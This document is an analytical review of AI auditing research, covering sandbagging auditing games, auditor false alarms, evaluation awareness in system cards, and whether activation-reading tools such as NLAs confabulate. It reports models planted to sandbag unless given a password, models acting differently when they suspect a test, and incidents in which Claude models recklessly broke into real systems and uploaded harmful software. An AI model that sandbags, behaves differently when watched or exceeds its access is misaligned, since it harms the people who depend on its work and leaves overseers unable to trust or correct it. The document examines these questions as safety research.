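An auditing game can hide whether a model has a flaw by including models that have none. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) describes a game of this kind that the UK AI Security Institute ran with two other organisations. Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test of one's abilities. A red team prepared five models, two of which underperformed unless their input contained a hidden password. The other three were benign. A blue team of three or four people had to identify which models were sandbagging.

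The rules resembled the information barriers in a crime laboratory. The blue team could not see the red team's methods or training data, or try to identify the public model each suspect came from. Anyone who learned any of this by accident had to disclose it. A referee enforced the rules, and the teams first played a practice game, partly to look for gaps in the barrier.

In the first phase of the real game, the blue team had 160 working hours to read the models' answers, try different prompts and examine activations. In the second, it had another 80 hours and could also train the models. It did not learn its first-phase results before the second phase began. The table shows how likely the team thought each model was to be sandbagging.

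| Model | Truth | Estimate after phase one | Estimate after phase two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Benign | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Benign | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Benign | 95% | 95% |

The team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Tossing a coin for each model would have classified two or three correctly on average. After the first phase, the team wrote that Cedar was the only model anyone should deploy.

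The most revealing mistake was about Yew. For comparison, the blue team had a small public model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which it knew to be benign. Yew was a copy of this model with extra layers that only made it look larger, but the team found it suspicious that Yew repeated commands that had already failed. Taylor and colleagues attribute this to the team's assumption that the suspects would be more capable than the comparison model, which led it to treat weakness as a sign of deception.

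An AI tool made a similar mistake about Baobab. The red team had trained this model to overuse double negatives and repeat the options in multiple-choice questions, harmless habits that it expected to confuse the auditors. An agent that analysed Baobab's answers to difficult science questions reported "strong evidence of sandbagging". Part of its evidence was Baobab's score of 49.9%, which the agent interpreted as a possible attempt to look neither too weak nor too strong. A very low score could also have looked like sandbagging, so it is unclear what score would have counted as evidence against it.

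Expectations were only part of the problem. The practice game also had two sandbaggers and three benign models, but the blue team accused none of the benign ones. Those models had no distracting habits, and the red team had made only a token effort to win. As in the fingerprint experiments, ambiguous evidence seems to have made errors more likely.

The team had no commercial client, but the scoring rules may also have influenced its estimates. To win outright, it had to put the probability of sandbagging at 90% or more for every sandbagger and at 50% or less for every benign model. All four of its high estimates in the first phase fell between 91% and 95%, and Taylor and colleagues think the team probably exaggerated to improve its chances.

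After the game, the two teams worked together to try more methods, this time knowing which models were guilty, and some looked promising. Taylor and colleagues don't count this as strong evidence that a blind team could have won with these methods, because a team under time pressure can try only a few and doesn't know which result to believe. Five models and one blue team are also too few to estimate how often auditors make such mistakes.

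### Auditors that can start again

A person who has learned the answer to an auditing game can't play it blind again. Expert auditors are also scarce, so researchers can't keep recruiting new teams. In 2025, Anthropic addressed both problems with investigator agents. Researchers can start many copies of an agent from the same state, with no memory of earlier attempts, then give a tool to only some of them and compare the results.

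Anthropic tested its agent on the game the four human teams had played. Under realistic conditions, the agent found the hidden objective 13% of the time. It tended to fixate on early hypotheses, like the agent in the invented hosting case. Anthropic then ran many copies in parallel and combined their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. Copies that start separately may fixate on different ideas, but combining their findings can't remove an expectation they all share from training.

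Erasing an agent's memory does not make it blind if the answer can still influence it another way, such as through its developers. Anthropic used the same game to improve and test the agent, so staff could learn which changes led to the known answer. The company took measures against this but warned that the results might still be unrepresentative.

An agent can also learn the answer from its training data, which may include the solution to a game published before the agent was trained. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested NLAs on the same model organism in 2026, they chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor because it had no knowledge of the published game. A published game therefore works as a blind test only for a limited time, unless researchers keep an older model available to play it.

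Even an auditor that doesn't know the answer has expectations about where to look. In the 2026 experiment, some runs could search all of the target's training data, while others could search only the text from its first stage of training, which contained the invented study. The runs with less data did better. Nobody had given the agent a misleading hint, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think it strongly expected a model's misbehaviour to come from later training, and mostly searched there when it could.

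The grading of audits can be biased too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the language model Claude Opus 4.6 to decide whether each report had found the root cause. They adapted an existing grader, adding a clause because they thought it gave too little credit to evidence from a model's internals. Two of them then graded 22 reports by hand and adjusted the rubric until the grader matched their judgments. They then froze it and applied it to every run.

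Freezing a rubric prevents researchers from changing it once they see which tool is winning, but it doesn't guard against bias in choices they made earlier. The added clause rewards the kind of evidence that NLAs supply. It is justified in that a correct finding should count wherever it came from, but the people who wrote it had also invented the tool under test. Hiding an auditor's tools from a grader would be difficult, because a report that quotes an NLA readout reveals that the auditor used an NLA.

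### What auditors find when there is nothing to find

The UK game is unusual because it includes benign models. Every target in AuditBench and the 2025 game has a planted flaw, so an auditor is right to expect one.

Some researchers tell the auditor that the model has a hidden behaviour. In *Distill to Detect*, Talaei, Chinta and colleagues (2026) trained small models to have a secret preference for owls or for the soft drink Fanta, then tried to make these preferences easier to detect. They told one auditing agent, Petri, that the model had a hidden preference and asked it to find that preference. They told a second agent only that the model might have a hidden behaviour, and they gave neither agent the topic.

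In roughly a quarter of the sessions, the auditor reported a preference for nuclear energy that nobody had planted. In about 60% of those sessions, or around 15% of all sessions, this was its only conclusion. The models may have had a mild preference for nuclear energy, as many models have opinions that nobody intended, but it was not the hidden preference that the auditor was supposed to find.

Talaei and colleagues therefore count how many separate sessions find the same preference, rather than concluding from a single session that a model has it. If each session independently had a 25% chance of producing the nuclear energy finding, there would be a 94% chance that at least one of ten sessions produced it. Counting sessions is an improvement, but it can't remove errors that recur. A quarter of sessions produced the nuclear energy finding, while Petri found the real preference for Fanta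 in only a third of its sessions before the researchers amplified that preference.

To measure false alarms properly, researchers have to audit models with nothing planted in them. Prasanna, Tay and Westover did this in October 2026 in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*. Their auditor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, finished its training before AuditBench appeared. It read a model's answers to up to 50 questions, such as what made it different from other AI assistants. Without a list of possible quirks to choose from, the auditor then described the model's hidden quirk or concluded that there was none.

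The researchers included two control models, an ordinary Llama model and a copy of it that they had trained on another ordinary model's answers. Under a prompt that forbade the models to deny having a goal, the auditor cleared the ordinary model of having a hidden quirk in only 8% of its attempts and the copy in only 18%. Under two milder prompts, it cleared the ordinary model in 49% and 53% of attempts.

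The target and the auditor both contributed to these errors. The prompt did not allow the ordinary model to deny having a goal, so it made one up, typically maximising user engagement. The auditor could see this prompt but still accepted the answer most of the time.

The value of an auditor's report, like that of a second examiner's agreement, is how often the auditor reports a flaw in models that have one, divided by how often it reports one in models that have none. Under the strictest prompt, the auditor reports a flaw in 92% of attempts on the ordinary model, so even if it caught every flawed model, the value would be only 1/0.92, or about 1.1. Such a report is almost worthless as evidence that something is wrong. Under the milder prompts, the value is at most about 2. If one model in ten had a hidden goal, more than four out of five reports of a hidden goal from an auditor with a value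 of 2 would still be wrong.

These figures apply to the bare claim that a model has some hidden quirk. A specific claim can be much stronger evidence. Prasanna and colleagues point out that most of the false reports described a vague goal that would fit almost any model. If an auditor instead reports that a model secretly favours Russia in policy discussions, the strength of that evidence depends on how often the auditor reports the same thing about clean models. It may almost never do so, but researchers have to run the controls to find out. A laboratory could do this for every finding in an audit by giving the same auditor several clean models and counting how often the finding recurs.

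None of these experiments shows how many false alarms the auditor's expectations caused. Talaei and colleagues' two agents had different instructions about whether a flaw existed, but they also questioned the model differently. A better experiment would give the same auditor the same clean models, telling it in half of the runs that a flaw is certain and in the other half that most of the models are clean.

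### Audits of released models

When a developer audits a model before release, nobody knows the answer, so nobody can reveal it to the auditors. But the auditors may know a lot about what to expect. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, gives several separate reasons for thinking that severe, pervasive misalignment is unlikely to have gone unnoticed in its models. These include the company's experience with earlier models and its alignment assessment of the current ones.

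These reasons are separate only if the first did not influence the second, as with a confession and a fingerprint match. People who have found earlier models mostly well behaved may read an ambiguous transcript more generously. The same document includes Claude's own review of the finished risk assessment. That review was not blind to the assessment's conclusion, and Claude belongs to the family of models under review.

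System cards, in which developers report their tests of a new model, give more detail. Anthropic published one for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes its description of how the company used AI tools to check whether Mythos 5.2 recognised its tests. An AI investigator with tools for reading the model's internals reviewed each transcript, and a judge model scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the readouts of the model's internals connected its awareness of a test to a specific choice it had made. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

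The judge had to know which suspected problem it was scoring, but it could have been blind to which model produced each transcript. This matters when comparing models, because a judge that expects newer models to be more aware of tests might score them higher. The description that cheema quotes leaves open whether Anthropic hid the model's name, and whether the investigator knew which trait the judge would score when it chose which readouts to report. If the investigator knew, it may have searched harder for signs of that trait.

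cheema has a different complaint, which is that Anthropic hardly estimates how awareness of a test changes what Mythos 5.2 does. Without such an estimate, readers don't know how far to discount the good behaviour in the other tests. Transcripts from ordinary use would help with both problems. If the same investigator and judge found test awareness in many conversations that were not tests, the 43% would mean less.

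### What outside testers hear from the client

An outside tester has less reason than the developer to want a clean result, but it often depends on the developer for information. METR (2026), a research nonprofit, evaluated Mythos 5.2 before its release. It tested how well the model could do AI research rather than whether it had hidden goals, but the arrangement shows what an outside evaluator can learn in advance. METR had access to the model, Anthropic's answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with an Anthropic researcher. METR did the work unpaid. It drafted its published summary, Anthropic could then review and edit the text, and METR approved the final version.

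METR (2026) lists its sources in more detail for the previous version, Mythos 5.1. It relied primarily on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and on background knowledge about earlier models. It supplemented these with a small number of its own tests, run over ten working days. The list doesn't show whether staff formed a view from their own tests before they read Anthropic's figures.

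In the system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic then cites METR as support, writing that METR's external testing "produced findings consistent with this assessment". METR had based its opinion mainly on information from Anthropic, so its agreement is closer to that of a verifier who has read the first examiner's notes than to the independent opinion a reader might take it for. The agreement is still useful, because METR's staff could have noticed that the information did not support the conclusion, and their own tests could have contradicted it.

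Developers do sometimes report findings that don't suit them. In the same document, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, from "very low" to "low", because Claude models had broken into real systems.

### Investigating incidents that everyone already knows about

Anthropic's assessment of those incidents, published in September 2026, was not blind at all. The assessors knew what the models had done, how serious it was and what their own company had already said about it. In July, after reviewing 141,006 test runs, Anthropic had reported three incidents and described them as closer to operational failures than to misalignment. In September, it concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly.

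The assessors therefore abandoned their July conclusion, which suggests that knowing it did not stop them from changing their minds. They also had new evidence, and they attributed the July conclusion partly to the wish to disclose the incidents quickly. But by September they may have had new expectations. Someone who knows that a model uploaded harmful software to a public repository will probably find its earlier reasoning more sinister than someone who does not. The company calls its ratings of how worrying each transcript is "subjective", and its summary mentions no rater who read the transcripts without knowing the outcome or the July conclusion.

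Anthropic did use a form of blinding on the models. The assessors took each tool output that Mythos 5 had received during the most serious incident and showed it, without the earlier context, to separate copies of the model. These copies were much more likely than Mythos 5 had been during the incident to conclude that the system was real.

Unlike Dror and Hampikian's comparison of DNA analysts, which used different people with different habits, this one used copies of the same model. But removing all the context removes relevant information along with biasing information. The original prompt said there was no internet access, which, if true, would have been a good reason to suspect a simulation. The experiment shows that context changed the reading, but not which part of the context did, or whether the model's own earlier reasoning mattered more than the prompt.

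Knowing about an incident also affects the search for others. Anthropic's first search missed a set of runs with internet access, which staff discovered in August while gathering transcripts for METR. One of those runs contained a fourth incident. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar severity.

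Finding the four known cases again is a useful check on the search, but the people who designed it knew what those cases looked like. A search for signs of internet access would miss any harmful act that left none. Anthropic's earlier pre-release checks gave no warning of misalignment this severe, partly because nobody had thought to test an exercise with mixed signs of simulation and reality and no permitted solution. Anthropic has since added tests for the behaviours in these incidents, and acknowledges that other gaps probably remain.

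METR has agreed to investigate the same incidents, initially for eight weeks, with wide access to transcripts and to staff who may share confidential information. This access helps METR find what Anthropic overlooked, but it also lets METR's investigators read Anthropic's explanation before they form their own. METR could keep the access and still get independent judgments if some of its staff assessed the transcripts before reading either of the company's accounts.

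## Do tools that describe a model's internals report what is there?

A tool that puts a model's activations into words can confabulate, so it may mislead even an investigator who has read none of the company's own explanations. A fingerprint examiner who doubts a colleague's notes can look at the print again, but an auditor can't tell from several thousand numbers whether "the model suspects a test" describes them fairly. How far to trust such a readout depends on how the tool learned to write it and how well its readouts matched known answers in researchers' tests.

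### How an activation oracle works

Karvonen and colleagues build an activation oracle from a copy of the target model. They run the target on some text and save the activations from one of its layers. They give the copy a prompt containing placeholder symbols and a question. As the copy processes the placeholders, the researchers scale the saved activations to the size of the copy's own and add them to it. The copy then answers the question as it would any other.

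Untrained copies do this badly, so the researchers trained theirs on about a million examples. Some questions were about instructions the target had received, such as to talk like a pirate. Others were yes-or-no questions about a passage, or asked for the words just before or after the point where the activations came from. The researchers could get all the answers from the text. Nobody knows the correct answers to questions about what a model intends or suspects, so an auditor who asks them is hoping that the oracle can apply what it learned from easier questions.

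Tools that describe a model's internals can sometimes report what is there. Karvonen and colleagues tested one such tool, an oracle, on models that had learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word in 21% of attempts, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool that also read the models' internals. For each test, the researchers wrote two versions of the question and kept whichever did better in a trial run. They warn that the oracle often guesses because it wasn't trained to express doubt.

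### How an NLA works

An NLA has two modules, which both start as copies of the target. The activation verbalizer receives a single activation and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The activation reconstructor receives only those paragraphs and predicts the original activation from them. Joint training reduces the reconstructor's error and rewards the verbalizer for text that makes the reconstruction more accurate.

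If h is the original activation, z is the description and AR(z) is the reconstruction, training tries to minimise this loss:

loss = average of ‖h − AR(z)‖²

The expression ‖h − AR(z)‖² is the squared distance between the two lists of numbers. Researchers usually report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which compares the loss with what they would get by guessing the average activation, h̄, every time:

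FVE = 1 − loss / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

If guessing the average gives a mean squared distance of 0.5 and the NLA's reconstructions give 0.2, the FVE is 1 − 0.2/0.5, or 0.6. A perfect reconstruction would score 1. The NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained on Claude models reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

Neither formula measures whether the description is true. The loss depends on the original activation and the reconstruction, so the description affects it only through the reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the loss doesn't require readable text either, and some of their early NLAs drifted into gibberish while their FVE went up. To prevent this, the researchers first train both modules on summaries written by Claude, and then penalise the verbalizer for moving too far from its usual way of writing.

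### How a false description can get a good score

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that reconstruction tests whether a description is sufficient to identify an activation, not whether the description is correct. For example, a courier looking for "the house with the Labrador" can still deliver the parcel if the dog is actually a golden retriever, as long as no other house on the street has a big yellow dog.

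*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested descriptions from a publicly released NLA, using the NLA's own reconstructor as the judge. The reconstructor picked the description of a given activation over a description of an activation from another conversation in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was the same description with one claim changed to something false, it picked the original only 60.2% of the time across 35 comparisons, with a standard error of 6.7 percentage points. That is hard to distinguish from the 50% expected from guessing.

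Denamganaï had to assume that the original descriptions were true. If some of them contained false claims, the judge was sometimes choosing between two false claims, and a score near 50% would not be surprising. The first result doesn't depend on this assumption. It shows how well a description can identify an activation, whether or not the details are right.

In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) replaced each of 1,517 specific claims in an NLA's descriptions with a false alternative to see whether the reconstruction got worse. It got noticeably worse for only about 2% of them. The reconstructions changed little when Dingeto paraphrased the descriptions but got much worse when he masked the content words, so the reconstruction score seems to depend on the gist. The 2% is a lower bound, because a related check detected a topic known to be in the activations only 28% of the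 time.

In *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, Zhang and Turner (2026) trained two NLAs on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. One started from ordinary summaries, and the other from nonsense that Claude was told to write, which was related to each text but false. Given an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, for example, Claude wrote that the craft came from 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages. After training, the two NLAs had almost the same FVE, 0.70 and 0.68. But when another Claude model checked their claims against the text, it rated 7.6% of the first NLA's claims as true and 0.7% of the second's. An auditor who knew only the FVE could not tell which NLA's claims were more often true.

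The second NLA may have succeeded because of the few true things it wrote. Even Claude's false summaries usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and reconstruction depends mostly on the paragraph about that word. When Zhang and Turner trained an NLA on that paragraph alone, it reached an FVE of 0.67.

### Whose knowledge is in the answer?

An auditor can get a correct readout and learn nothing about the target from it. Suppose the target reads a sentence about the United States, and a verbalizer correctly answers that the country's currency is the dollar. The target may have been representing the dollar, or the verbalizer may have found only "United States" in the activations and supplied the dollar from its own knowledge.

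*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tested two methods that came before activation oracles. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains a model to answer questions about activations, and Karvonen and colleagues built on it directly. Patchscopes uses a model without this training. As a baseline, Li and colleagues gave the same language model the original text and the question, but no activations.

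The questions covered six topics, including currencies and athletes' sports. On Llama 3, LIT and the baseline both averaged 0.64, while Patchscopes averaged 0.38. On a second model, Ministral, LIT averaged 0.61, the baseline 0.68 and Patchscopes 0.27. LIT did use the activations, since it had no other access to the text. But a tool that only recovered the text from the activations could have done just as well. Li and colleagues confirmed this by training a model to recover the text. Answers based on that text were about as accurate as LIT's on most topics.

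To test whether a verbalizer was using its own knowledge or the target model's, researchers needed facts that only one of the two had learned. They invented people, gave each a country and a favourite food, drink, music, sport and board game, and trained models on their biographies. The prompts contained a person's name but none of these facts. At first, the facts fitted the stereotypes that the names suggested, and the verbalizer LIT named the right country 72% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the facts among the people and trained a new target on them, LIT's accuracy fell to 3%. Its answers matched the original stereotypes more closely than they matched the facts the new target had learned.

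In the last version, the names and facts were both fantasy, so stereotypes were no help. The researchers varied which model had learned the facts. The table shows each method's accuracy, averaged over the six kinds of fact.

| What the target had learned | What the verbalizer had learned | LIT | Patchscopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The invented facts | Nothing about them | 0% | 0% |
| The invented facts | The invented facts | 24% | 35% |
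| Nothing about them | The invented facts | 27% | 37% |

The last row shows the results of the mismatched-knowledge test. The target was an ordinary Llama 3 whose training data did not include these people. Li and colleagues gave it prompts with their names, saved its activations, and had a verbalizer trained on the biographies answer questions about them. A faithful verbalizer would have scored zero, because the target's activations did not contain the facts. But both methods scored about as well as they did when the target had been trained on the facts.

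Lucky guesses probably explain part of those scores. Each kind of fact had at most ten possible answers, and Patchscopes produces many outputs and gets credit if any of them is right. But the verbalizer didn't get the answer from the target, whether it remembered the answer or guessed it. The first row is harder to compare with the others because that test had more possible answers.

This affects how to interpret the 2026 auditing game, in which the target had learned from fabricated documents about the errors of reward models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made their NLA from the target, as a developer would in a real audit, so the verbalizer had also learned from those documents. When its description of a recipe conversation mentioned reward models, the idea could have come from the activation or from the verbalizer's own training. The source matters little if the auditor only wants to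 know whether the target has learned about these errors, because the verbalizer is a copy of the target, but it matters a great deal if the auditor wants to know whether the target was representing reward models when it added chocolate to the recipe.

Karvonen and colleagues tested their oracles on a similar set of invented people with shuffled facts, which the oracles had never trained on and so could not have remembered. The oracles answered about 14% of the questions correctly on the open models, up from 5% without training, and 35% on Claude Haiku 3.5. These scores are low, but they suggest that better-trained verbalizers extract some information that exists only in the target. This information may also be hard for any tool to find, since a simple statistical classifier trained directly on the activations in Li and colleagues' experiment was right only about 25% of the time.

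There is similar evidence for NLAs. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked a small model, Qwen3-8B, to guess the native language of people who had written essays in English. It was more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the essays. The same was true for guessing bloggers' ages and when books were written, for almost all of the 32 wordings the researchers tried. The descriptions therefore contained information that the model had picked up from the text but could not report when asked. The advantage may be smaller for stronger models, since Claude Opus 4.8 could infer much more from the text alone.

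### How often are NLA descriptions wrong?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran their NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary passages and had another Claude model check each claim against the passage. According to figures cited by Zhang and Turner, 64% of the claims about themes were true, compared with 28% of those about named people or things and 24% of those about other details. The false claims were usually related to the passage's subject. For a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA's output named a specific chronicle that the passage did not mention. For a two-line poem about a rabbit, the output quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the poem.

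Claims that came up in the descriptions of several neighbouring words were more likely to be true than claims that came up only once. Anthropic therefore reads NLA descriptions for their themes and tries to confirm findings by other methods. Looking for repeated claims helps filter out random inventions, but it doesn't catch mistakes that the verbalizer makes consistently.

The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training. This was a little surprising, because deleting true claims from a description damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, so training should have favored true claims.

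In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) repeated the training on three open models and got a worse result. The share of claims that the text did not support rose as reconstruction improved. One passage stated that a singer named Jonn Hart was really called Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA's description was correct that the passage was about somebody's real name, but it gave the name as "Kristopher Ellis" and, a few words later, "Tracy Ellzell".

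They also tested four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models. The table shows how many of the claims lacked support and how often another language model, given only the description, picked the passage's true continuation out of ten candidates.

| Target model | Claims without support | Correct continuation chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 98.0% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 96.6% |
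| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3% | 98.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4% | 99.0% |

A reader can still learn a lot about the passage from a description in which three-quarters of the claims are unsupported. This makes confabulation harder to notice, because an auditor who checks whether a readout fits the conversation will nearly always find that it does.

The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tracked claims that were verifiably false. Lek and colleagues also counted claims that the text neither supports nor contradicts, such as a description that mentions a red car when the passage mentions only a car. The two teams also used different judges, and one studied Claude models while the other studied smaller open models, so the false-claim rate could be flat in one setting and rise somewhat in the other. Lek and colleagues found a rise of at most 11 percentage points,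 so most of the unsupported claims were there before reconstruction training began.

A more important limitation for audits is that both studies test only claims about the text the target was reading. Lek and colleagues explicitly exclude claims about hidden computation, which are the ones an auditor most wants to use, so a readout such as "the model suspects that this is a test" would not have counted as right or wrong. Such claims might be more accurate than invented names, since they are closer to themes than to details, or less accurate, since no one can check them and correct the tool. The error rates don't settle which is true.

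### Can better training reduce confabulation?

Bazzani and Mossing added a reward for claims that a judge could verify and a penalty for false ones. When they applied it throughout training, the descriptions made fewer false claims, partly because they became vaguer. One baseline description wrongly named a Korean language club at a specific university, while its replacement mentioned an "academic event or presentation" involving Korean language or culture. Applying the reward only briefly at the end of training improved accuracy with little loss of detail. But the judge gave no credit or penalty for claims about the model's inner state, because it could not check them, so the method improves the part of a readout that an auditor could already have checked against the transcript.

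Lek and colleagues changed the reconstructor instead. An ordinary reconstructor makes a single best guess, so a description can rule out many possibilities without increasing the reward. Suppose an activation could point north, south, east or west. A description that narrows this to north or south is informative, but the best guess is the average of the remaining directions, which is the same for those two as for all four. Their version, Flow-NLA, models the whole range of activations that fit a description. It reduced the share of unsupported claims from 84% to 72% on Qwen, from 78% to 61% on Gemma and from 81% to 73% on a third model, Apertus, but most claims were still unsupported.

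### Where expectations enter

An NLA's initial expectations come from the summaries it trains on. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.5 write these summaries, using a prompt that they acknowledge "deliberately leads the witness". They asked Claude what a language model reading each passage "must be 'thinking about'", rather than asking for a summary of the passage. The verbalizer therefore learned to describe activations from Claude's guesses about how language models think. To limit this bias, the researchers used mostly ordinary text rather than chat transcripts, so there was usually no AI assistant whose motives Claude could speculate about. They did not closely study what biases remained.

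Zhang and Turner tested whether an expectation planted in the summaries would survive reconstruction training. They first added a sentence to every summary saying that Carthage must be destroyed, which no modern language model is likely to believe. The verbalizer learned to repeat the sentence, but reconstruction training removed it completely within 100 steps. They then had Claude work a love of Carthage into the summaries, which made it harder to separate from the rest. Carthage still appeared in 9% of the descriptions after 100 steps, but in only 0.6% after 200. The descriptions have a length limit, so the verbalizer does better if it uses the space for words that help the reconstructor.

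This is reassuring about biases that have nothing to do with the text, but less so about biases that vary with it, because those can help the reconstructor. If Claude's summaries described every cautious reply as "suspicious of the user", the reconstructor could learn that this phrase means a cautious reply, and training would tend to keep it. An auditor would then read that the model was suspicious when it was only cautious. Nobody has reported a test of this kind of bias, but the NLA that started from nonsense shows that false wording can survive training when it helps the reconstructor.

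An auditor's question to an activation oracle can also introduce expectations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained several oracles and found that simple rewording moved their scores by about 10% in either direction. One question was "Why did the assistant answer with this?", and an alternative was "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?" The second question includes a possible motive, which could lead the oracle to agree.

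A question can lead to confabulation even if it doesn't suggest an answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked an oracle about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, it invented an explanation about a memorable brand name, including why users had supposedly chosen it. They find such inventions harder to recognise than an NLA's, because the question gives the oracle a cue to build on, so they give more weight to what an NLA mentions unprompted. Their oracles had only minimal training on one narrow set of questions, which probably made both problems worse. However, an NLA may never mention the subject the auditor needs to know about.

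*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a method meant to separate reading an activation from answering questions about it. One model reconstructs the source text from the activation without being given any question. A second model then answers the question from the reconstructed text alone, so an auditor can check whether the text supports the answer. On activations from Llama 3.1, this method scored 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.49 for the best method that was given the question while reading the activation. It also invented patients' names much less often when the source was a clinical summary. However, the first model is designed only to recover the text that the target read, which an auditor normally has already, so the method offers little help in finding out how the target interpreted that text.

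### Evidence that the descriptions reflect the activations

If a description captures something the target uses, changing the description should change what the target does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this with a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". Claude Opus 4.6 normally ended the second line with "rabbit", and the NLA's description of the activation between the two lines already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two reconstructed activations to the target's activation at the same point. When they made the added difference large enough, the model stopped writing "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings. The method worked about half the time and sometimes produced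 odd verse.

A second experiment addressed the objection that an edit that mentions mice might just make the model more likely to write "mouse". The system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description, which gave the model no number to copy, and applied the difference in the same way. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than when they pushed its activations in a random direction. However, the behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it on the public version of the model.

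These experiments are good evidence that the reconstructor turns words into changes that affect the target model, but weaker evidence that the original descriptions were accurate. The difference between a text about rabbits and a text about mice might push the model towards mice even if the verbalizer had mentioned rabbits by mistake. A stricter test would make the same kind of edit to claims known to be confabulated and check whether the effect disappears.

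The audit of Opus 4.6 provides a different kind of support. An early version of the model sometimes answered English questions in another language. In one conversation that ended in Russian, the NLA's descriptions referred to Russian well before the user mentioned vodka, the first obvious cue. From this, the researchers suspected faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer. They later found such examples, which confirmed the cause without relying on the NLA.

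### Measuring whether a model suspects a test

Researchers can't look up whether a model believes it is being tested, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed conditions that ought to affect this belief and checked whether the NLA's descriptions also changed. For each transcript, they took descriptions from 50 random points in the model's replies. If any of the 50 referred to a test, they counted the transcript as showing awareness of being tested.

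The researchers first compared tests with real use. According to Anthropic, the descriptions showed awareness of being tested in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive behaviour while coding and on 26% of the problems in a popular coding benchmark, but in less than 1% of ordinary conversations. The researchers then rewrote the prompts of eleven tests to look more realistic. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all eleven, although several differences were small enough to be due to chance. Finally, they derived a pattern from prompts stating that a test was under way and added it to the model's activations. This raised measured awareness on all six tests they tried, and subtracting the pattern lowered it.

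All three results went in the expected direction, even in transcripts where the model hardly ever mentioned a test. But the first two have the weakness that Li and colleagues identified. Test prompts look different from ordinary conversations, and realistic prompts look different from artificial ones, so a verbalizer that recovered only the text and then judged whether it looked like a test could have produced the same results. The third result is harder to explain this way because the researchers changed the activations directly. It shows that the NLA can detect the idea of a test when somebody has put it there, but not how often the NLA reports that idea when it is absent. The best evidence on that is the low rate of such reports in ordinary conversations.

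The percentages are useful for comparing tests, but they don't measure how strongly a model suspects a test, since reading 100 points in each transcript instead of 50 would have raised them. In the blackmail scenario, the descriptions showed awareness less often than the model's own words did, partly because the 50 points often missed the short passage where the model stated its suspicion. Even descriptions taken right next to such a passage did not mention it. The absence of any mention of a test in an NLA's descriptions is therefore weak evidence that the model suspects nothing.

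An auditor usually also wants to know whether the suspicion changed what the model did. Bazzani and Mossing studied a simpler version of this question by giving Qwen3-8B multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint and having a judge decide from an NLA description whether the hint had caused a wrong answer. The judge's accuracy stopped improving early in training, and none of their changes to the NLA raised it much. They cite a separate experiment in which several tools, including NLAs, were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. They suggest that activations may contain little information about what the model would have done otherwise. An auditor can find that out by removing the hint and running the model again.

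## What does a tool's suggestion do to the auditor who reads it?

A false readout does no harm if the auditor ignores it, but people find it hard to ignore a computer's suggestion, even when told to. In an AI audit, the auditor is often another language model, which learned from human writing and may have picked up human habits of judgment.

A readout that mentions flattery could bias the auditor toward reporting flattery, whether or not the target flatters anyone. It could add noise, making the auditor's conclusions vary more without favouring any particular answer. Or it could distract the auditor, who studies the readout instead of questioning the target. A larger budget may make up for distraction, but neither a larger budget nor averaging removes bias.

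### Telling a model what to expect

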